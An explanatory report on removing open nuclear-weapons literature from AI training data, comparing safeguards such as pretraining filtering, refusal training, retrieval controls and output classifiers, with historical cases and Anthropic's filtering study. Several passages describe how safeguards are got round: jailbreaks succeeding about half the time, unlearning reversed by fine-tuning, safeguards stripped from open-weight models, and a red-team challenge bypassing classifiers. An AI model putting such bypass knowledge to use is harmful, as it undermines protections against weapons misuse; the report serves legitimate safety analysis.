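# Removing nuclear weapons literature from AI training data while it stays on the open web

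## Training data, search, and what each safeguard blocks

A large language model is a program that composes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains it with an automated process that adjusts the program until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the public web. Some of that text comes from the open nuclear literature, the unclassified or declassified publications on nuclear weapons and their physics that anyone may read. This literature includes reports that governments have declassified over the decades and many publications by physicists and historians.

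Developers worry that a capable model could help someone work towards a weapon. One response is pretraining data filtering, which removes documents or passages from the text before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, noted that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The filtered literature stays on the open web, and many models now come with a search tool. How much a filter achieves therefore depends on whether a model learned a document's contents in training or finds them by searching.

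### Two routes into an answer

A document can influence an answer through the model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. If many documents in the training text state the same fact, the finished model can usually reproduce it without access to any of them. Researchers check for this knowledge with a closed-book test, in which the model gets only a question. The knowledge is spread across the weights, so a developer cannot simply delete a document after training. Methods for "unlearning" a subject exist, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a government-commissioned synthesis of research, cites work that reversed their effects with fewer than 100 examples of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text).

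The other way information can reach a model is through the prompt, which is everything the model is given when it writes an answer: the user's question, the earlier conversation, and whatever the surrounding software adds. When a model with a search tool issues a query, the software runs it and copies passages from the results into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Developers have good commercial reasons to offer search, since it makes answers more accurate and current. A user can also add information by pasting in a page or uploading a file. Researchers can test this route with an open-book test, in which they place the relevant passage in the prompt and then ask the question.

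Search results and pasted text reach the model in the same form, but the developer's software runs the search and can withhold a page, while only the user decides what to paste.

The two routes also work together. A technical report assumes background knowledge, and a model can understand one partly because it has learned physics from ordinary textbooks, which a filter aimed at weapons text would leave in place. This is one reason to expect a filtered model to cope well with a passage it has never seen. O'Brien and colleagues found this in biology, the only weapons-related subject they tested.

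### Where each safeguard acts

Pretraining data filtering is a data-level safeguard, meaning that it changes what the model learns. It is the earliest safeguard, applied before the model exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge it effective against some unwanted capabilities but list several difficulties: the cost of sifting very large datasets, filter errors, the many languages of the web, and passages that are harmful in one context and harmless in another. The last is a serious problem for nuclear text, because reactor engineering, medical physics and arms-control history share vocabulary with weapons work. Filtering seems to suit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours such as producing offensive text.

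After pretraining, developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights but changes how the model responds to requests for it. In principle, it covers information from both training data and search, because a refusal does not depend on the information's source. However, users find phrasings that get round it. According to the 2025 synthesis by Bengio and colleagues, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still bypass models' safeguards about half the time.

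Circuit breaking is also applied after pretraining, but unlike refusal training, it disrupts the model's internal processing of a harmful subject. The model then has trouble with the subject whether the information comes from its memory or the prompt, so circuit breaking can work against fetched and pasted text, where filtering the training data cannot.

A retrieval-level safeguard controls which documents the search tool may fetch or pass to the model. It could drop certain sites from the results, or discard a flagged passage before it enters the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another form, keeping dual-use material (material with both peaceful and harmful applications) in separate databases open only to trusted users. None of this affects what the model learned in training.

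The last safeguard is the output classifier, a second model that reads the conversation and flags or blocks harmful content. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built one for nuclear conversations with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. A classifier can catch a harmful answer wherever the model got the facts. The 2026 assessment by Bengio and colleagues rates input and output filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though they require extra computing and are vulnerable to some known attacks.

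| Safeguard | Where it acts | Knowledge in the weights | Passages from search | Text the user pastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Text corpus, before training | Keeps much of it out | No effect | No effect |
| Refusal training | Model's behaviour, after pretraining | Withholds it, if the refusal holds | Same | Same |
| Circuit breaking | Model's internal processing, after pretraining | Suppresses it | Hinders their use | Hinders its use |
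| Retrieval-level safeguard | Between search tool and prompt | No effect | Blocks them | No effect |
| Output classifier | The conversation | Blocks the answer | Blocks the answer | Blocks the answer |

Developers tend to combine these measures so that one may catch what another misses, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. Only a developer who hosts the model can rely on all of them. Retrieval controls and classifiers are separate software, so a person who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) can leave them out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so a downloaded copy keeps it, though fine-tuning can remove it.

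### Uplift and marginal uplift

Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do when a model helps. Uplift studies, as Bengio and colleagues describe them in the 2026 report, compare how well people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline, such as internet access alone. Marginal uplift is the improvement over an explicit baseline, in this case a search engine and a library.

The idea owes much to the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which such models add to the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They went through seven commonly cited kinds of misuse and found that past studies had mostly not measured this quantity clearly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) turns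 the same thought into a calculation for developers. The developer estimates the risk in a world without the assistant, from the time it would take to cause harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that time. It then estimates the risk with the assistant deployed, first without safeguards and then with them, using tests of how long users need to find a hole. The result is a subtraction:

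uplift = risk with the assistant and its safeguards − risk with no assistant

On this measure, a model can give out alarming facts and still score zero if everyone who wanted the facts already had them. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot for nuclear weapons, where the open literature is large. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a model has to look something up, its uplift is probably limited, because a person could use the same search tool without the model.

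That argument is sound for finding a document but weaker for understanding one. A novice gains little from a technical report they cannot follow, and a model can explain the report, which a search engine does not do. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that general-purpose systems let novices find information already on the internet and put it in context faster than searching would. They say these systems can also convey some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally gain by doing the work. One study they cite found that a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

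One recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, and the results were generally not statistically significant. Those studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers. All of this evidence concerns biological or chemical weapons. Weapons treaties and secrecy laws already restrict researchers in those fields to harmless substitute tasks, and nuclear work is presumably at least as hard to study openly.

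If developers compare each new model with the one before it, the baseline also moves, and each step may look acceptable while the total grows. The same report warns about this accumulation.

### What design knowledge leaves undone

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), engineers who can make and assemble the components, and some reason to believe the weapon will work, which established programmes gained largely by testing. Design knowledge has long seemed easier to obtain. People often support this view by citing the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which young physicists at a US weapons laboratory attempted a design from public sources.

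Nuclear material is harder to get and to hide than weapons knowledge. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium gives off detectable emissions or requires large, observable plants, whereas the final steps of building a weapon can be done in small laboratories. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore focused on the material, because the need for it limits weapons programs and efforts to produce it can reveal them. Allison and Herzog also count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the complete fuel cycle and have not built a weapon. Knowledge alone is therefore not enough to produce a bomb, though these states may simply not want one.

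The same paper contains a formal model that puts a limit on what design help can achieve. It tracks two abstract indices: a proliferator's capability to evade detection, P, which starts at 20, and the capability of the outside world to detect, D, which starts at 50. Technology, with AI as the fastest-moving part, pushes P upwards along an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years and g is the growth rate. The number 120 is a ceiling, and the stated reason for it is that "throughput and material constraints bound capabilities" even for someone with superintelligent design aids. In the fastest scenario, where capability initially doubles about every seven months, P reaches about 105 after three years. Without the ceiling, the same growth would bring it to about 710.

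Allison and Herzog assumed this ceiling rather than deriving or measuring it, and they call it a stylised proxy. Even with the ceiling, the risk is not small. The expected number of undetected attempts at a weapon over ten years is 0.17 in the slowest scenario and 0.40 in the fastest, and it rises to 1.44 if more states decide to attempt a weapon as detection falls behind. Raising the ceiling to 140 adds about 15% to the risk in the fast scenarios. The model also concerns states with programmes to conceal, and someone with no route to fissile material is much further from a weapon than any of those states.

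AI might also loosen the material constraint. Allison and Herzog think language models may guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, and may make tacit knowledge easier to acquire. They also report the opposite view, that states have historically struggled to absorb complex new technology into nuclear programmes. Which view proves right affects what a filter should cover, because one that removes only text about weapon design would leave text about the fuel cycle in the training data.

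### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how the two routes combine. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that a task requires a certain set of facts. An unfiltered model can produce 80% of them from memory, and a filtered one 10%. An open search tool supplies 90%, and a restricted one 30%. Suppose too that the routes are independent, so that whether the model has learned a fact says nothing about whether search would turn it up. A fact is then missing only if both routes miss it:

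coverage = 1 − (share missing from memory) × (share missing from search)

With no safeguard, the missing share is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. In this example, a person working without a model finds 60% of the facts.

| Safeguards in place | From memory | From search | Coverage | Compared with 60% unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 98% | 38 points more |
| Data filter only | 10% | 90% | 91% | 31 points more |
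| Retrieval control only | 80% | 30% | 86% | 26 points more |
| Both | 10% | 30% | 37% | No gain |

The filter removes seven-eighths of the model's knowledge of the material but lowers coverage by only seven points, because search fills nearly all the gaps. Coverage would still be 90% with a perfect filter and search available, or 80% with search completely blocked and no filter. Coverage has gaps only where both the model and search lack the information.

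The entry "no gain" is correct only if the 37% that the model supplies lies within the 60% the person would have found anyway, which is plausible when both draw on the easiest sources. If the model's facts were independent of the person's, the two together would cover about 75%, so the model would add 15 points.

The independence of memory and search is doubtful for a similar reason, since well-known facts appear often in training text and also rank high in search results. If the overlap were as large as possible, coverage in the four rows would be 90%, 90%, 80% and 30%, and the filter alone would have no effect. With the smallest possible overlap, the first three rows would reach 100% and the last 40%. In both cases the combination stays well below the unaided person, so the ordering holds even though the exact figures change.

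Counting facts is also a poor measure of ability. Someone may know every fact on a list and still be unable to do the task because they lack skill or material, and a model may help a great deal by explaining facts the person already knows.

Coverage figures don't measure how much a model helps someone use the facts. This matters most for pasting, which bypasses the retrieval control completely. If the person who found 60% of the facts unaided pastes those pages into the filtered model with its restricted search, the pages and the model's remaining memory together cover only 64%. But the model can now explain all of those facts, answer questions about them and point out where two sources disagree.

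## The open nuclear literature and attempts to withdraw it

The worked example assumed that a person without a model could find 60% of the facts a task requires. That figure was invented, but in the 1960s a US weapons laboratory tested how far capable people could get with the open nuclear literature alone. Since then, the US government has tried several times to withdraw nuclear information from the public, with mixed results.

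### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and US analysts were writing about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would follow. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know how much the published literature would help such a country. Its work on this question ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Most of the public record comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

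The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished physics doctorates and had no background in weapons. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular post at the laboratory in 1966. They expected to finish in one year but took three, working part-time, for a total of about three person-years.

They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all contact with classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because managers feared that a weapons designer might raise an eyebrow and reveal that they were on the right track. Their goal was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that even a few such weapons would affect a small nation's foreign relations.

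Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design the following April. They then briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies without knowing whether the design would have worked. After their final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department notice from December 1967, Fulton told colleagues that the three had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design".

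Nobody built the device, so this verdict rests on the judgement of Livermore's own designers. The physicists also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discussed possible security leaks both there and in the open literature. The Energy Department blacked out the details, so outsiders can't tell whether a leak helped the physicists.

When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the more distinguished scientists who built the first bombs, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on nuclear physics and reactor technology. Much of that work was ordinary science, of the kind that a weapons filter leaves in the training data.

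The experiment tested only a design on paper, and nobody had to obtain plutonium or make any components. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had a weapons laboratory, explosives plants and workshops, and that it could make plutonium. An appendix to the report listed plutonium production as the major expense, with the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million in the money of the time and yearly running costs, including several hundred salaries, at about $10 million. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder.

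The experiment also had no comparison group. It gives a baseline for strong physicists with a good library, but it doesn't measure a language model's marginal uplift, which depends on how many of the three person-years the model would save and whether weaker physicists could succeed with its help.

The Energy Department released part of the report on the Nth Country Experiment in 1995. According to *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr 2003), its reviewers withheld the whole bibliography of unclassified publications that the physicists read, and specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable. They cut a second report, on the briefings, even more heavily. The National Security Archive has appealed the cuts to the second report. It thinks they probably went too far, because they seem to include an account of one design choice that the first report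 already contains. Burr and the Archive still accept that design information deserves special protection.

Every item in the withheld bibliography was unclassified, but the selection was secret. It had taken capable people three years to make and would save a newcomer much of the search.

### Restricted Data and The Progressive

The reviewers made their cuts on the ground that the reports contained Restricted Data, which Congress defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or which sources they used, so lawyers often call such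 information "born secret". The Livermore physicists needed clearances for weapons information because whatever they worked out from public sources would be secret as soon as they wrote it down.

In 1979 the government applied the same law to a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly, on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February an editor sent the manuscript to the Energy Department and asked it to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

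Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, recorded the arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). The magazine's lawyers said that anyone who searched diligently could find everything in the article, and that other nations already had the information or could get it. Its editor thought publication would show that the country's security did not depend on secrecy. The government's lawyers conceded that some of the information was public but argued that public facts could become dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". They also claimed that the article contained a core of information that no one had published before. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose published writing on the hydrogen bomb the defence had drawn on, supported this claim in an affidavit.

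Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and he thought that even the public parts owed a lot to Morland's skill in recognising which facts were relevant and asking the right questions. He thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and move faster, but he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and many skilled people. About 26 years after the first US test, only five countries had the weapon.

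Warren based his decision on what he called a "disparity of risk", since a court could later correct a wrongful restraint on the press but not a nuclear war. A group of scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court, so he offered both sides a panel of five mediators, two of them senior weapons scientists. The offer failed, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind in American history.

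The injunction held back the information only briefly. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a US senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper printed his letter, and several more threatened to. The government dropped its case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, a little over seven months after Warren's order. No higher court ruled on whether the government may restrain a writer who worked from public sources.

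The Argonne letter is evidence against Warren's finding that the concepts were not public, but it doesn't completely refute it, because physicists who already understand an idea can recognise it in scattered publications where a newcomer would miss it. This is also the strongest part of the government's case for worrying about a language model, because a model trained on a wide range of documents can do some of the selecting and combining that Warren credited to Morland, even if all those documents are public. Removing one document would do little to prevent that.

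### Technical reports after September 2001

The *Progressive* case concerned a text that had not yet been published. In autumn 2001, after the 11 September attacks, US agencies removed documents that had been public for years. Officials worried that records published for people concerned about health and safety could help someone attack the facilities described in them.

*CDC Briefs Community on Status of LANL Historical Document Retrieval* reported at the time that the Energy Department had taken many documents off its website on national security grounds. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of organisations representing people who live near US weapons plants, wrote to the energy secretary to object. It complained that the missing records included environmental reports that federal law required the department to make accessible. Its members used these reports to check whether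 the plants obeyed pollution laws.

Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press (2002) that unclassified technical reports had also disappeared from the website of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists had built the first atomic bombs. A post on an engineering forum, *Restrict Access to LANL Reports due to 911?* (2001), quotes what seems to be a reply from the laboratory's library attributing the change to a request from the NNSA. The post is weak evidence because the poster was anonymous, but it fits Aftergood's account.

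A larger removal followed in 2002. After a front-page *New York Times* story in January about declassified papers on producing biological weapons, the government withdrew many thousands of declassified documents from public access. The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, a commentary written four years later, called this "probably prudent" but objected to the steady growth of controls on unclassified information that followed, which led to a White House memorandum in March 2002 on safeguarding information about weapons of mass destruction.

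Copies of at least some of the Los Alamos reports survived. Aftergood complained that researchers now had to spend time tracking down a copy or produce inferior work without one. The extra work fell on everyone who used the reports, including historians and safety researchers, and a patient adversary could presumably track down copies too. The public couldn't easily judge whether the removals did more good than harm, because the agencies had not said exactly what they removed. OMB Watch, a group that monitors the government, had to file freedom-of-information requests to ask.

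### The Iraqi documents of 2006

In the third case, the US government opened a website in March 2006 for documents captured in Iraq, at the urging of Republicans in Congress who hoped the documents would show the danger Saddam Hussein had posed. The archive held millions of pages, mostly in Arabic. According to NPR's *U.S. Site Suspended for Posting Nuclear Documents* (2006), papers on Iraq's nuclear research first appeared on the site in September.

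About a dozen documents from before the 1991 Gulf War caused the alarm. They contained charts, diagrams, equations and long accounts of work on a bomb. *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets* (Singel, 2006) relayed the *New York Times* report that nuclear experts thought the documents went beyond anything else on the internet. A. Bryan Siebert, a former director of classification at the Energy Department, called the release "very irresponsible".

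Some weeks earlier, in October, scientists at Livermore had complained to the NNSA, according to Reuters' *US scientists protested Web site nuclear data* (2006), citing the *Times*. Managers there alerted the intelligence director's office, which ran the site, and the government removed two nuclear papers from it. A federal official said the objections had "stayed at the mid-levels". European diplomats said the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, had protested privately to the US ambassador, but his spokesman denied that anyone from the agency had approached him.

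The government suspended the whole site on Thursday 2 November, after the *Times* asked about the complaints. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, defended the original posting in an interview quoted by Aaj English TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, but agreed that the government should protect anything that might help people build such weapons. Republicans saw the papers as a reminder of the threat from Saddam, and Democrats called the release "a dangerous political ploy", in the words of the Lawrence Journal-World (2006).

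Experts disagreed about how dangerous the papers were. One intelligence official compared them to a road map that helps "only if you have a car" (Cornwell, 2006, *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website*). By the car, the official presumably meant the material, plants and people that Livermore's physicists had assumed. The Federation of American Scientists was more sceptical still. In a commentary, it called the claim that some document amounts to a guide to the bomb a cliché that had recurred since the 1940s, and noted that the basics had long been public. It accepted that some nuclear secrets remain, and it chooses not to publish detailed weapon blueprints.

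The nuclear papers were online for about five to nine weeks, and anyone could download them. News reports that week did not establish whether anyone had kept copies. It would be unwise to assume that nobody did, especially since the morning after the site closed, the *Times* told readers around the world what had been on it.

### Withdrawal at the source and removal from training data

If a government withdraws a document at the source and no copy survives, nobody can read it, no search tool can fetch it, and no developer can later train a model on it. A company that removes the same document from its training data changes only its own future models, and everyone else, including rival developers, can still use the document.

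Most of this advantage depends on whether copies exist. The table compares the two measures for a document that some people have already copied.

| Who or what | Withdrawal at the source | Removal from one company's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who goes to the original site | Loses access | No effect |
| Person who already has a copy | No effect | No effect |
| Model already trained on the document | No effect | No effect |
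| That company's next model | May learn it from copies | Does not learn it, if the filter catches the copies too |
| Other companies' next models | May learn it from copies | No effect |
| Search tool | Finds it only if a copy is online | No effect |

A developer that respects a withdrawal may still have a copy of the document in training text it collected earlier. The government would have to ask every such developer to delete its copy.

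Secrecy lasted longest for information that the government never released. The Livermore reading list was still secret in January 2025, almost 58 years after the experiment ended, while the injunction against *The Progressive* collapsed within months. The comparison is imperfect, because Dobson and Selden later told journalists about some of their sources, and nobody outside the government can know whether other people have assembled an equally good list. Still, it suggests that governments gain more from reviewing information carefully before release than from trying to withdraw it afterwards.

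Withdrawing a document can be useful even when copies survive, because the copies are harder to find. AI probably reduces this benefit. A researcher in 2002 needed considerable effort to track down a missing report, whereas a model with a search tool can try dozens of queries with almost no effort from its user, unless the developer restricts the search.

Takedowns also attract attention. The lawsuit over Morland's article made it famous and provoked the letters that defeated the suit. A developer can filter a document without telling anyone it exists, and the neighbours of a weapons plant can still read the original. But when developers filter quietly, outsiders cannot check what they removed, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they looked for details of developers' filters.

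We have not checked whether any government withdrew or restricted nuclear documents in 2025 or 2026 and gave AI as the reason, so the lack of a recent example here is not evidence that there was none.

Both measures depend on someone deciding which documents are dangerous, which even the government found difficult. Its reviewers cleared the Iraqi papers, and weapons scientists then objected to them. In 1979 eminent physicists gave sworn evidence on opposite sides. A company building a filter faces the same disagreements with less information, because people who know which details are still secret usually cannot share them.

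## Anthropic's test of removing weapons text from training data

In August 2025 Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), an unusually detailed account of how a company tried to decide which documents are dangerous. The researchers removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from a training corpus and measured what the resulting models still knew. The filter had some effect, but a few months later an Anthropic employee explained why the company had decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons.

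### Choosing a classifier

The researchers needed a classifier to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness, so that they could remove those above a threshold. It had to separate weapons text from ordinary science and use little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. They compared six methods, two of which were versions of the same design. Some relied on a constitution, Anthropic's term for a written description of which content is harmful and which is acceptable.

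| Method | How it judges a document | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, decides | Moderate |
| Prompted constitutional classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, reads the constitution and flags violations | High |
| Holdout loss | Compares a general model with one specialised in weapons text; the document is suspect if the specialised model predicts it much better | High |
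| FastText | Statistics on words and pairs of words | Very low |
| Named-entity matching | Density of names from a list of worrying terms | Lowest |

Nobody had a labelled set of documents to test these on, so the researchers generated one. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The harmful ones were answers by a version of the same model without refusal training to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

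The researchers graded every classifier except the name matcher by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, but it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have cost too much to run over an entire training corpus. The fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 with a far smaller model, so the researchers used it for the full scan.

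Chen and colleagues also tried combining the fine-tuned classifier with other methods. Adding the name matcher made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents it flagged. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step backfired, and models trained on the result did slightly better on harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ from their synthetic ones, and that labelled examples convey a subtle definition of harm better than a prompt does. A filter's F1 score on synthetic documents poorly predicted how well it would work on a real corpus.

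### Training models in pairs

To measure the filter's effect, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the unfiltered corpus and one on the filtered one. Filtering shrinks a corpus, and a model trained on less text usually learns less, so they drew the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool to give both models the same number of examples.

The researchers tested for harmful knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. They tested harmless abilities with MMLU, its chemistry and biology questions in particular, and with tests of mathematics, prose and computer code. Chemistry and biology mattered most because they are close to weapons science, so a filter that removed too much would lower scores there first.

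A lower threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. The researchers tried a range of thresholds and plotted the trade-off. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each), and none of the harmless tests showed a significant drop. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering appearing to hurt at some thresholds and help at others. The researchers seem to have chosen the threshold using the same tests they then reported, which may have made the result look slightly better than it was.

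### What the 33% measures

Chen and colleagues summarised this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets 25% right. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it:

share of the above-chance margin lost = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting chance is a sensible way to score a multiple-choice test, but someone who sees only the headline figure might imagine a much larger change. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The headline figure is also more uncertain than it looks, because both models scored only slightly above chance. Depending on where the two accuracies fall within their ranges, filtering could have removed anywhere from 25% to 41% of the model's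 accuracy above chance.

Even the unfiltered model scored low. Li and colleagues had already measured GPT-4 at 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions and 59.7% on its chemistry questions, and Zephyr-7B, a small open model, at 65.5% and 44.2%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) put four openly available models at 78% to 86% in biology and 65% to 77% in chemistry. Chen and colleagues call their model medium-sized and give no parameter count. The model's score suggests that it was far weaker than the models Anthropic was selling, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the same filter would affect them.

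Other evidence on larger models is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew. That study removed individual tokens (the word fragments a model processes), while Anthropic removed whole documents, so the finding may not apply to Anthropic's method.

OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. In tests for the Code World Model report, one such model, gpt-oss-120b, still scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions, about the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4%. This does not prove that OpenAI's filter failed, since it may have targeted more dangerous material than WMDP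 contains, but a model trained on CBRN-filtered data can still know most of what WMDP's biology questions test.

### A CBRN filter tested without nuclear questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) originally had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Researchers now use a somewhat smaller version, which has 1,273, 1,987 and 408 questions on those subjects according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget chosen subjects. Neither version has a nuclear or radiological category, so Anthropic tested its filter without any nuclear questions, although it described the filter as covering CBRN weapons.

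The harmful documents used to compare the classifiers also came from WMDP questions, so the F1 scores do not show how well any classifier detects nuclear text. The most sensitive check for collateral damage covered chemistry and biology. If the filter had removed reactor physics or radiotherapy along with weapons text, the damage would have appeared only in the overall MMLU score, diluted by dozens of unrelated subjects. The filter may well have removed a lot of nuclear material, but Chen and colleagues did not report how much, and their results do not show what difference removing it made.

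It would be hard to write a nuclear version of WMDP. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li and colleagues asked about its precursors and components, or about closely related subjects. At least two experts checked each question, and two more looked for sensitive information in every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then reviewed the set against US export controls. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private test. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge. This is good evidence that the public biology questions are a reasonable proxy for the withheld ones.

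Someone attempting the same for nuclear weapons would face the "born secret" rule, under which an author without a clearance could write a classified question by accident. An author with a clearance would know what is classified but would need the government's permission to publish. These obstacles may partly explain why public research on filtering has concentrated on biology.

Li and colleagues came closest to nuclear subject matter in a side experiment on ordinary physics. They used CUT, their method for making a trained model forget a subject, to try to remove physics from Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on school and college physics questions fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while its mathematics score barely changed. Developers who want a nuclear filter have a harder task, because they need to keep general physics and remove only the part that concerns weapons.

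WMDP is also limited in the subjects it does cover. Li and colleagues warn that many of their biology questions come from open-access papers that probably appear in training data, so a model may have memorised the answers without understanding them. A high score does not establish that a model could put the facts together, though Li and colleagues think a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon.

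### Jerry Wei's case against relying on filtering

By January 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, had explained on X why the company decided against filtering training data as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. He began with filtering's main advantage, which is that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject cannot help with it, even if someone bypasses the model's refusals or steals its weights, and few other safeguards offer this protection.

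Wei's first objection was that removing only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had "relatively small effects" on the models' abilities in those fields. He did not say which experiments he meant. If they included the August 2025 test, his description is compatible with the published fall of 2.9 points, which is small in absolute terms but is a third of the margin above chance.

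Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei accepted that more research might have improved them, but he thought success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would make the models much less useful to scientists, and he was not sure the reduction in risk would justify the loss.

Li and colleagues had run into the same overlap when they tried to remove knowledge from trained models. Their unlearning method, CUT, left Zephyr-7B's score on college biology almost unchanged, at 64.6% against 65.3%, but lowered its virology score from 52.4% to 22.9%. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. Filtering may be more precise than unlearning, but it still has to separate dangerous text from harmless text within the same subjects.

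Wei also objected to filtering because he expected it to become less useful as models use tools to do more of their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. He wrote that Anthropic had also tried to filter "this kind of data", but that doing so did not give enough assurance against misuse. By "this kind of data" he presumably meant the material that models fetch with their tools, although the phrase is ambiguous.

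He preferred Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which monitor conversations with the finished model, because the company can adapt them to different threats and update them when people find new ways around them. There is some evidence that they work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described a public challenge in which people tried to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. The company cautioned that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

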